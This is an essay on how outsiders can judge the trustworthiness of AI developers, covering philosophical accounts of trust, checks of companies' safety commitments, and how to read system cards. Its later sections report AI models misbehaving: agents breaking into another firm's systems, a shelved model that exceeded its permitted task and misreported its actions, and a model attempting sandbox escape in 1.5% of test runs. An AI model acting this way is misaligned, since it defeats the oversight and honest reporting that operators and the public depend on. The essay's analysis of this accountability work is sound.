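# Judging whether AI developers deserve trust, not just their models

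## What it means to trust a developer and why model tests are not enough

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. It tests its models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, and for bad behaviour, such as deceiving users. Most of what outsiders know about this work comes from two kinds of document, both written by the developer. A system card is a report published with a model that describes its tests, results and safeguards. A safety framework is a published policy stating which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards.

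A developer that tests its own models has a good deal of control over the evidence. It picks the tests and the version of the model to run them on, which may differ from the version customers get. It also decides how hard its testers try to draw out an ability that the model does not show at first, and which results to publish. A regulator or buyer who reads that a model passed is relying on choices they did not see, so the result is only as credible as the company that made those choices. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) described outsiders as often ill-equipped to tell whether a developer's actions match its stated principles.

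Suppose two invented companies, Alder and Birch, publish identical reports saying that their new model failed every task that would have helped an attacker build a biological weapon. Alder's earlier reports included unfavourable results, and outside testers who repeated its work got the same numbers. Birch once tested a weaker version of a model than the one it sold, and corrected its report only after a journalist found out. Given these records, a reader might estimate that Alder would publish such a report about a dangerous model one time in ten, and Birch six times in ten. If the reader initially thought each model was equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and assumes a safe model would always produce this report, they should now be about 91% confident that Alder's model is safe and about 63% confident that Birch's is. These numbers are made up, but the difference in confidence comes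 entirely from the companies' records, since the reports are identical.

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) argue in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* that people who use an AI assistant trust both the assistant and its developer. Users can misjudge the competence of either one, or its alignment, meaning how well its aims and incentives fit with the users' own. An assistant deserves trust only if it can do what it is supposed to do and serves its users' interests. That requires a developer with the skill, motives and commitments to build such an assistant.

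One of the paper's examples is a user who trusts an assistant to book holidays to suit their taste, as a friend would, when it is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for access. A test of how well the assistant books flights would not reveal the problem, because the fault lies in what the company wanted. Users also have few ways to find out what a product optimises for or which safety checks its developer ran. The argument is philosophical, and the paper gives no data on how often this happens. Still, its authors work at Google and Google DeepMind, so they have little reason to be hostile to AI developers.

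### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trusting someone involves relying on them to do a particular thing while being vulnerable to harm if they do not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, philosophers generally think it also requires an extra factor, but they disagree about what that factor is. The modern debate owes much to Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) and its example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. They relied on Kant without trusting him, so if he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down.

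*Trustworthy AI* (Kelp and Simion, 2024) retells an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley that shows how trust differs from prediction. A colleague brings extra sandwiches to work every day. You can reasonably predict that there will be more tomorrow, but you have no right to feel betrayed if there are none, because the colleague never owed you any. Trust involves the kind of expectation that gives you a claim on someone. Similarly, if a developer has always tested its models for a certain danger, an outsider can predict that it will do so again. Once the developer has promised to run those tests, the outsider can hold it to that promise.

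Trustworthiness means being competent, honest and reliable in a given matter, whether or not anyone trusts you. As the philosopher Onora O'Neill writes in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, "Trust is the response. Trustworthiness is what we have to judge." Either can exist without the other. Kelp and Simion imagine an impeccably trustworthy person whom a prankster has surrounded with false evidence against them, so that nobody who sees it ought to trust them. Manzini and colleagues give the opposite example of Volkswagen, which programmed its diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and run cleaner during it. Its customers trusted the company, and the official results gave them a reason to. Likewise, a survey showing that the public has confidence in an AI developer is little evidence that the developer is trustworthy.

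### Four accounts of trustworthiness

Baier argues that trusting people means relying on their goodwill, that is, on their caring about you or about what you have entrusted to them. Her later lecture *Trust* adds a belief in their competence. Her view has influenced fiduciary law, which governs people who hold power over someone else's interests. An assessor who follows her would look for times when the company gave something up out of concern for other people, such as by delaying a launch over a problem that nobody outside knew about. Critics answer that we trust strangers without assuming they feel any goodwill, and that a con artist relies on a victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. A more practical problem is that outsiders cannot see a company's goodwill, and companies can imitate it well in their advertising.

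Baier also proposed a moral test that is easier to use. She argued that something is rotten in a relationship of trust if it survives only because the truster makes successful threats or the trusted party hides its breaches. Applying this test to a developer means asking whether its customers and the public would still trust it if they knew what it knows.

Russell Hardin, whose theory the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, based trustworthiness on self-interest rather than goodwill. On his account, the people you can trust want to keep their relationship with you, so they count your interests among their own. An assessor would then need to find out what the company stands to lose, in sales, reputation or lawsuits, if the people relying on it come to harm. The standard objection is a sexist employer who treats women on his staff decently because he wants them around to daydream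 about. His wish to keep them gives him reason to protect the interests they would notice him neglecting, but not their interest in not being daydreamed about, which he can neglect unnoticed. Similarly, an AI developer that needs repeat customers has a strong motive to fix failures that customers notice, but a weaker one to prevent harm that falls on strangers or that nobody can trace back to it.

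The University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* summarises Hawley's commitment-based account of trust. On her account, to trust people is to believe they have a commitment and rely on them to meet it, while to distrust them is to believe they have the commitment but not rely on them to meet it. A doctor who never committed to prescribing opioids does not deserve distrust for suggesting another treatment. Being trustworthy means avoiding unfulfilled commitments, whatever the motive, which takes caution in making them as well as diligence in keeping them. The assessor's task is therefore to list the company's commitments and find out whether it kept them.

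One problem with Hawley's account is that a company could apparently avoid being untrustworthy by promising nothing. Hawley would reply that commitments can be implicit or come with a role, so a firm that advertises its caution has made some without writing them down. That helps, but the vaguer the commitment, the less anyone can predict from it. A developer can also keep a commitment by luck. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, describes a friend who forgets a promise to meet you at the pub but turns up anyway, having promised someone else the same thing. Similarly, a developer might finish its promised tests before a launch only because a chip shortage delayed the launch. That would be little evidence that it will keep its word next time.

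O'Neill asks people to judge "competence, honesty and reliability in the relevant matters", using evidence they can grasp, in a passage in REF's *O'Neill 1*, a case study from Britain's national assessment of university research. For a developer, that means asking whether its staff can run sound tests, whether it reports what they find, and whether it does both every time. But the essay *Which comes first* points out that untrustworthy people have to pretend to be trustworthy, so they will try to withhold the evidence, tamper with it or bury it in publicity. Records compiled by outsiders are therefore better evidence than the developer's own.

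Goodwill and self-interest would explain why a company might behave well next year, but outsiders have to guess at both. Promises and past conduct are on record, so it makes sense for an assessor to start there, with Hawley and O'Neill, and to use Hardin's question about incentives to decide where to look most closely.

### Whether anyone can trust a company

These accounts mostly began with individual people, but a company has no single mind, and its safety and sales teams may want different things. Accounts based on interests or commitments extend to companies more easily, since companies have interests, sign contracts and make promises. O'Neill was thinking about institutions from the start. Goodwill is harder to attribute to a company, and according to Hawley, in *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* (2017), Baier herself doubted that her account could easily cover organisations.

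Hawley went further, suggesting that we may only be able to rely on groups, and that talk of trusting them is loose speech we could give up while losing little. She compared a group's public statement to a reading from a complex machine. We can hold the people who designed, run and maintain the machine responsible for its accuracy without supposing that the machine itself vouches for anything. If the reading is false, we can resent those people, even if we don't know their names. She argued that anyone who thinks groups can be trustworthy now has to show it, though she did not claim to have proved that they can't be.

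Bennett gives the example of a factory that locals suspect of polluting the water. They can test the waste water themselves, study the evidence the company has filed with the regulator, or take the company's word. Taking its word carries a risk that testing the water does not, because the people speaking for the company could have chosen their words to mislead. In Bennett's view, a group can properly be trusted if it can make commitments, act on them, and respond to reasons that others put to it, and many companies can do all of this. Trusting a company is also not the same as trusting its staff. An organisation full of honest people may still break its promises because it is badly run, and a good one can stay dependable when the staff change. Bennett concedes that anger at a company itself, such as the anger at BP after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, may be confused, but the argument does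 not depend on such anger.

Bennett's argument seems stronger than Hawley's when applied to AI developers. A system card differs from a thermometer reading because its writers know that regulators and customers will act on it, and they choose its contents with that in mind. Outsiders are also less able to check for themselves. They can examine a released model, but that will not show them an earlier version, a model the company keeps for its own use, or an accident inside its offices. On those matters they have to take the company's word or go without the information. If Hawley is right, little changes for the assessor, who would ask whether the company is reliable and which people answer for it, and would read the same records.

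### Conduct that outsiders can check

Trust is usually a three-part relation in which one party trusts another to do something. A verdict on whether a developer deserves trust is useless unless it specifies what the developer is being trusted to do. A developer might protect its models and its customers' data from theft extremely well, and so deserve trust on security, but say nothing about failures until a newspaper reports them. That developer lacks candour, which means promptly and voluntarily telling those affected what they need to know, including anything unfavourable.

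The philosopher Karen Jones has observed that two people can count on you for incompatible things, so that you can be trustworthy to one only by failing the other. A developer is in that position if it has promised a corporate client to keep an incident confidential while the public counts on hearing about it. (An incident is an event in which a model or its developer's safeguards failed in a way that caused harm or could have.) Anyone who calls a company trustworthy should therefore say who can trust it and what they can trust it to do.

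By 2019, more than 80 organisations had published ethical principles for AI, but these had not helped much because they seldom specified what anyone would do. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) proposed that developers demonstrate their trustworthiness through verifiable behaviour. The idea comes from the earlier paper by Brundage and colleagues, which defined a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement for which people can use evidence and arguments to assess how likely it is to be true. "An outside organisation will test each model before release, and we will publish its findings" meets that definition, while "We take safety seriously" does not. The first statement is also a commitment, which for judging developers means a public statement by a company that it will or will not do something, specific enough to check. Brundage and colleagues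 drew a comparison with air travel, where passengers trust the technologies, laws and institutions around a plane rather than a manufacturer's safety campaign.

Avin and colleagues wanted similar mechanisms for AI, including auditors with access to restricted information, payments to outsiders who find faults, and a system for sharing incidents. They acknowledged that auditors help only if people trust them, and that a company that reports its own incidents damages its reputation and has little reason to go first if it suspects its rivals will keep quiet. They mostly left motives out of scope. Brundage and colleagues wrote that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

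Checking a developer's conduct reduces how much people must take on faith, though they still need some trust. Manzini and colleagues observe that the more evidence people have for their expectations, the less they need to trust. They also note the complaint that a company improves its reputation as soon as it signs a public commitment, but often faces few consequences for breaking it later. The company's conduct after signing is therefore better evidence of whether it deserves trust than the signature itself.

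The natural place to begin is whether a company keeps its commitments, reports its tests honestly, and admits incidents promptly and in full. Outsiders can check each of these without knowing what anyone at the company intended. They can compare it with something the company does not control, such as the date a model went on sale, a result from a third-party assessor (an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or examines its conduct), or the account of someone an incident harmed.

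## Checking whether a company keeps its commitments

A commitment is useful as evidence only if two people checking it separately would reach the same conclusion. AI companies rarely word their promises that precisely, so much of the work of checking them is turning vague statements into questions with definite answers.

### Five steps for checking a promise

The first step is to find the exact wording of the commitment and save a dated copy. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, reviewed hundreds of company documents and found that companies often retire old pages or bury important ones several layers deep. Wording can also change between signings. When seven companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023, their promises covered models more powerful than any already released. By September, when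 eight more signed, the White House had changed this to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. A company trailing the leaders could therefore build a new model that the September wording covered but the July wording did not. The document a promise comes from also matters. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a voluntary safety framework and a separate one that it wrote to meet legal requirements such as California's.

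The next step is to split the promise into yes-or-no questions. "We will test our models thoroughly and share the results" contains at least two promises, and a company could keep one while breaking another.

The next step is to set a deadline and decide what would count as proof, before looking at what the company did. Assessors who do this afterwards will be tempted to accept weaker evidence from companies they like than from companies they don't.

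Each question then gets one of four answers: kept, broken, amended or uncheckable. "Amended" means the company changed the wording before the deadline. "Uncheckable" means outsiders cannot tell whether the company kept its commitment. If a company misses a deadline and then loosens the rule, the assessor records both. In 2024 Anthropic voluntarily disclosed that it had finished a round of safety tests three days after its three-month limit. It lengthened the limit to six months, explaining that this would avoid rushed testing. Three days is trivial, but an assessor who read only the new limit would not know about the miss.

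Every company that Wang and colleagues examined had publicly described its models' capabilities, as promised, but these descriptions also help sell the models. Keeping such a promise is only weak evidence that a company would keep one that cost it money.

One promise in Anthropic's safety framework can be taken through all five steps. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, commits Anthropic to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining what dangers its models pose and why it thinks it is justified in going ahead. Each report must cover all the models publicly available when it is published. Anthropic also promised to give the unredacted text to all its staff with regular clearance. The first report appeared in February, so the next was due by late August.

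| Question | Acceptable proof | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did Anthropic publish a new report by late August 2026? | The report itself, with its date | Kept. It came out on August 14. |
| Did the report describe the risks as they stood on that day? | The period that the report covers | Amended. On July 8 Anthropic allowed itself an earlier cut-off date, and the report stops at July 15. |
| Did all regular-clearance staff receive the full text? | Confirmation from staff or an outside reviewer | Amended. On July 8 Anthropic reduced this to at least 200 employees. |
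| Did at least 200 employees receive it? | Confirmation from staff or an outside reviewer | Uncheckable from Anthropic's public log. |

Anthropic did the work of writing the report and publishing it on time, but the amendments put other people at a disadvantage. The July change allowed the company to have fewer employees who can compare the full text with the public version, and those employees are well placed to notice a misleading cut. However, the same update began requiring Anthropic's public reports to show where it had removed material, which helps outsiders. Anthropic also had a sensible reason for the earlier cut-off date, since it wanted to avoid rushed analysis of very recent changes.

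None of this looks sinister, but an assessor who started from the July wording would have missed both changes. Anthropic amended the policy four times between April and July 2026. It keeps the old versions online, most with marked-up comparisons, so assessors have little need to save their own copies.

### What 16 companies did about their White House promises

Wang and colleagues applied a similar method on a much larger scale. Sixteen companies signed the White House commitments, 15 in 2023 and Apple in July 2024. Their eight promises included having people attack their models to find weaknesses, sharing information about risks, marking AI-generated media, and protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run the model. The researchers turned excerpts from the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on all of them, for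 a total of 480 scores. Two researchers scored everything separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. News reports, leaks and outside research did not count.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 indicators out of 30, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%. On securing model weights the average was just 17%, and 11 companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. (Wang and colleagues print 22.9% for this average in one place, but the company scores they describe work out to 17%.)

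A zero means the researchers found no proof. The company may have done nothing, or it may have done the work without disclosing it. Nondisclosure is easiest to excuse on weight security, because a detailed account of the defences could help a thief. The promise also barely applies to some signatories, which build few models of their own. Even so, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points for weight security, which suggests a company can disclose something useful without revealing much sensitive detail.

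Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only one of the eight promises, on public reporting, committed the companies to publish anything. They defend their scoring by arguing that the companies made the promises publicly, to much attention, and have said they favour transparency. That seems a fair reason to criticise companies for silence, but it does not make disclosure part of the other seven promises. Most of the zeros for those seven should therefore be recorded as uncheckable rather than broken.

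High scores also need careful reading. The companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, but many got full marks because they make neither. The eight that make them averaged 84%. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company did something else that worked against it. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation there. And since all 30 indicators count equally, a company can offset a lost point for failing to secure its model weights with a point for supporting student training.

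The study is therefore better evidence of what companies were willing to disclose than of what they did. As a low-effort remedy, it suggests that each signatory publish a report six months after signing that lists what it did about each promise and whether it would have done the same without signing. The second item is more valuable because outsiders learn nothing new from a promise to carry on as before.

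### When a company changes its promise

Safety frameworks sometimes have to change, because tests go out of date and refusing to revise a bad one would make a company less safe. But a promise does not restrain a company that can rewrite it whenever it becomes inconvenient.

Several things help to distinguish a company that honestly revises a commitment from one that is trying to get out of it. A change made years before the commitment would constrain the company is less suspicious than one made the week before. It also matters whether the company learned something it could not have known when it made the promise, and whether it took on a new obligation in exchange for the one it dropped. An assessor should also ask what the people relying on the promise had been led to believe.

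Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* is a good test. The May 2025 version required certain safeguards for certain dangerous capabilities. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed stronger security than the company had in place, Anthropic promised that "we will pause training" until it had that security. Under a footnote, however, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It would then admit the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

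In version 3.0, Anthropic moved many of the stronger safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It now promises to delay a model only if the model could do or greatly speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams, and only in two situations, with Anthropic itself judging the evidence in both. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and the promise lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has the risks contained.

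In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals did not match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it is well ahead. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in use.

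Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change when announcing it. First, its tests were less decisive than it had expected. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but slower laboratory work had not shown that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone, since the research institute RAND had described the highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible". In the policy itself, Anthropic added that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

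The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. The 2023 version of the policy said "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, had quoted those words to rebuke a critic who thought the conditions for a pause were unclear. Another critic, Oliver Habryka, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz also points out that a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic cross a danger threshold if a reckless rival had already crossed it, whereas the new policy lets Anthropic cross first. Neither Mowshowitz nor Habryka wanted the company to stick to an unworkable rule, and Mowshowitz thanks it for announcing the change in advance, but both think it should still face consequences for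 breaking its word.

The timing of the rewrite looks bad for Anthropic. The company had not reached the point of having to pause, but two weeks earlier it had reported that it was hard to rule out that its models could fully automate a junior researcher's work. Crossing that threshold would have required it to argue in writing that it had the risks under control. The new policy dropped both the threshold and the requirement, though Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model, as it had promised at an earlier launch. Anthropic had made a similar change in May 2025, the month it first activated its stronger safeguards, when it amended them so that they no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that the threats in question did not call for such protection. That may be right, but changes made just before a rule takes effect deserve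 a close look.

Some of the company's reasons are better than others. Nobody could have known in 2023 how ambiguous the tests would prove, so changing course on that basis looks like honest learning. Competition is a weaker reason. Williams and Freund note that the original policy already had an exception for an extreme emergency caused by a reckless rival, so the company had thought about the problem and promised to pause anyway.

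In exchange, Anthropic committed to the Risk Reports and a public roadmap of safety goals. Williams and Freund were unhappy with the rewrite at first but warmed to it, largely because of these additions. They still compare the arrangement to a pupil grading their own homework, because Anthropic sets the goals and judges its own progress.

Dropping the commitment to pause was more honest than leaving it on the website when Anthropic no longer meant to carry it out. But the company still got out of a commitment that had led some people to support or join it. Anthropic followed the old policy while the burden was moderate. It built the required safeguards against helping people with little expertise make biological and chemical weapons, and it describes the burden of doing so as reasonable. It dropped the pause when it expected the burden to become severe. An assessor could reasonably put some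 faith in Anthropic's promises to publish reports and maintain existing protections, but very little in any promise to stop while its rivals continue.

Other developers have done the same. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported in July 2026 on the AI Safety Index, whose reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause at specified danger thresholds. The Future of Life Institute, which runs the index, has long campaigned for tougher action, and its reviewers share its worries, so an assessor should compare a company's old and new wording before repeating the finding about that company. If the finding holds for all four, competition is a more likely explanation than a failing specific to one of them, and it will put the same pressure on their future promises.

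### OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power

A company can also fail to keep a promise without amending it. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years.

OpenAI's 20% promise was less precise than it sounded, because the company did not publish how much computing power it had or how it would count the share. It also did not arrange for an outsider to check. The promise was for 20% of OpenAI's 2023 computing power, and because the company was buying chips as fast as it could, that amount would soon be a much smaller share of the total.

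OpenAI broke up the team less than a year after forming it, when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had at times struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported the same month, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never gave it close to 20%.

The four years run until mid-2027, and OpenAI could in principle still meet the target by spending the computing power on similar work. Someone who had only the company's documents would have to rate the commitment "uncheckable". Given the insiders' accounts, "broken" seems more accurate, at least as regards the researchers who joined the team expecting those resources. OpenAI could have prevented this dispute by stating an amount of chip time for each year and naming an auditor.

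### Promises kept at a cost

OpenAI's more recent record includes two decisions that slowed its own work. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the company announced on August 7, 2026, that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI said it would test the model further and stop internal work that did not meet stricter security rules.

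Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave more detail. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. The large run restarted on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which also confirmed the "critical" rating and promised a release soon.

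Whether this counts as keeping a promise is debatable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had always said it would act if its models' capabilities got ahead of its safety work. That promise is too vague to check because it doesn't specify a threshold or an action. OpenAI's safety framework does require stronger safeguards while the company is developing a "critical" model, and the limits on Astra fit that requirement. But the two-week pause followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said its response went beyond the existing framework, so the pause is better classed as a precaution than as a kept commitment.

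OpenAI was also under a lot of pressure. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its own safeguards were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Losing weeks to a rival that kept going was a real sacrifice. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described it as possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model over hacking concerns. Yet a company whose agents have just broken into another firm's systems has good reason to be seen fixing the problem, whatever it cares about. The pause shows that OpenAI will respond to a serious public failure, but it is much weaker evidence of what the company would do if nobody had found out. Outsiders also have to rely mostly on OpenAI's word that the training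 stopped.

The other decision came on September 28, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the model fell slightly short on safety. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said it had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, which covered whether the model stayed within the task it had permission to do and how it reported its own actions.

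Earlier that month, OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra had described an alignment test that could block a model from internal use. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 shows that a bad result can stop a launch, but it concerned public release, so it does not prove that OpenAI applies the internal-use rule to its own staff. The decision is more informative than the August pause in one respect, because no public accident involving GPT-6.1 had forced it.

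OpenAI probably gave up little by holding the model back, though. Gangwar (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra and two other models that same month, so it had plenty of new products to sell. Hardin's question about incentives also applies, because a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did is a nuisance to paying customers, which gave OpenAI commercial grounds to hold it back as well. The August restrictions did more to protect third parties, such as other companies whose systems an escaped agent might attack. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the tests on an unreleased model.

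OpenAI would earn more trust by holding back a model to protect people who were not its customers, when customers wanted the model, rivals had already matched it, and no recent incident had put the company in the news.

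## Reading what a company discloses about its tests

A system card can mislead readers about how safe a model is even if every statement in it is true. An assessor can catch many such problems by asking the same questions about every card, starting with those whose answers could make the rest of the card irrelevant.

1. Is the version on sale the one the company tested? Developers often test several snapshots of a model while they are still training it, so each result needs a snapshot name or date.
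2. When did the tests run, and when did the card come out? Tests that finish the night before a launch leave no time to fix anything, and a card that arrives weeks later is no help to people who have already started using the model.
3. How hard did testers try to draw out dangerous abilities? A model can fail a task because it refused, lacked the right software or got only one attempt. The card should give the number of attempts and the tools, and state whether anyone tested a version trained not to refuse.
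4. Are there results both with and without safeguards? Results without them show what the model can do, and results with them show what an ordinary user can get it to do.
5. What result would have stopped the release? A limit that the company wrote down before testing is worth much more than a judgement it made afterwards.
6. Which tests did the company run but not report? Outsiders can rarely answer this fully, but a test that featured in the last card and is missing from the new one is worth asking about.
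7. Who paid for the benchmark (a standard set of test questions), and who has seen the answers?

A company sometimes has a good reason to leave an answer out. Publishing the questions from a biological weapons test could help an attacker and would spoil the test. But the company can usually say how many questions there were and who wrote them without revealing the questions themselves. If it doesn't, the assessor should record that answer as undisclosed rather than guess.

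### How a true number can mislead

The sums below are illustrations with made-up figures, except where they name a source.

Suppose a company trains ten variants of a model, each with a true score of 70% on some benchmark. Luck moves each measured score up or down, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. If the company tests all ten and publishes only the best result, that result will average about 73%, because the highest of ten such scores tends to land about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value, assuming the luck follows a bell curve and is independent for each variant. On a test of dangerous abilities, the lowest score is the most flattering, and publishing only that one would understate the model's abilities by about the same amount. A company can address this by stating how many variants it tried, or by testing the winner again on fresh questions.

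Small samples can also hide failures. A card might report that a model gave no harmful answers in 300 attempts. A model that fails 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of producing that result (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05), so the test can only rule out failure rates above about 1% at 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of trials gives this limit approximately for any test with no failures. If users sent the model a million similar requests a day, a failure rate of nearly 1% would mean nearly 10,000 failures a day. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, and those trials would have to resemble what real users do. Three hundred rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than 300 different questions.

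A low rate can also mean a large number of events. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape from a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, in 1.5% of test runs, a figure from a system card, and that Anthropic and other companies conduct hundreds of thousands of runs or more. At that rate, a hypothetical 200,000 runs would include 3,000 attempts. It would be unfair to use this calculation to estimate Anthropic's actual total, because the model could not complete its task in those tests without escaping, and the rate in ordinary work could be much lower. Readers need the rate, the number of runs and a description of the situation, and a card that gives only one of the three can alarm or reassure them for no good reason.

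### Llama 4, FrontierMath and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Three disputes from 2024 and 2025 show what happens when a company leaves these questions unanswered, but they are weak evidence of how the same companies report their tests today.

In April 2025 Meta released a model called Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The score ranked second, but it came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation, not the version it released to the public. Meta's announcement mentioned the experimental version, though few readers would have realised that it differed from the public one. When the Arena ranked the public version, it came 32nd. The Arena's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they tightened their rules. Meta replied that it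 experiments with all kinds of custom variants, and it denied a separate rumour that it had trained the model on test questions.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) showed that the Arena had let a few favoured companies test many models privately and publish only their preferred model's score. Meta, Google and Amazon had benefited most, and Meta had tested 27 private variants before Llama 4. In the researchers' simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. They then entered several private variants of their own on the real site and gained from it, even when the models were identical or nearly identical. Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised. The Arena disputed their analysis and said that developers who submitted fewer models had not been treated unfairly, because any developer was free to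 submit more.

Luck probably explains only a small part of a 100-point gain. If each variant gets 3,000 votes, chance moves its score by about six points, so picking the best of ten identical models would add only about ten points. The rest would have to come from real differences in how much voters like each variant. A company that sells the variant voters like best has not misled anyone about that variant's popularity. Meta's fault was more basic, because it advertised one model's score and released a different model.

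FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. On December 20 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark only after this announcement, in a revised version of its paper. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. The next month Epoch apologised and said its contract had prevented it from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3. It also said that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions but had verbally agreed not to train on them. An OpenAI researcher said the company had not used the problems to develop o3.

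The version of o3 that went on sale in April 2025 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it, compared with the 25% OpenAI had reported the previous December. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different selection of problems for its own test, and OpenAI staff said they had tuned the public version for speed and everyday use. The lower score could therefore have an innocent explanation, and nobody has shown that OpenAI cheated. The late disclosure was still harmful because people who read the 25% score in December could not take OpenAI's access to the answers into account.

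Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to developers and paying subscribers on March 25, 2025, without a model card (its name for a system card). It published the card 22 days later, on April 16, and critics said it gave too little detail about dangerous abilities. Google replied that the March release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it published cards when a model became generally available. But people were already using the model for real work, and calling it experimental did not reduce their risk. A company may reasonably give a few testers an early version before it finishes the paperwork, but an assessor should count the days from when the public first gets access, whatever the company calls the release.

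### What late-2026 system cards disclose

Anthropic has published its recent system cards more promptly. The card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 came out with the two products on November 9. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and hacking and is open to everyone, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards. Because the card covers both products, a buyer has to check which level of safeguards each result applies to.

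The card also includes a summary by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and the summary answers several questions on the checklist. METR (2026) recorded that it had examined an early snapshot under an unpaid agreement and that its observations dated from September 23, which was 47 days before the release. METR drafted the text, Anthropic had a chance to review and edit it, and METR then signed off on the final version. The company's role in the wording is a real weakness, but readers can allow for it because METR disclosed it.

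An outside organisation's findings may rest partly on evidence supplied by the company it is assessing. METR reported that, for the previous model, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave it scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. It described the information from Anthropic as one of its main sources of evidence.

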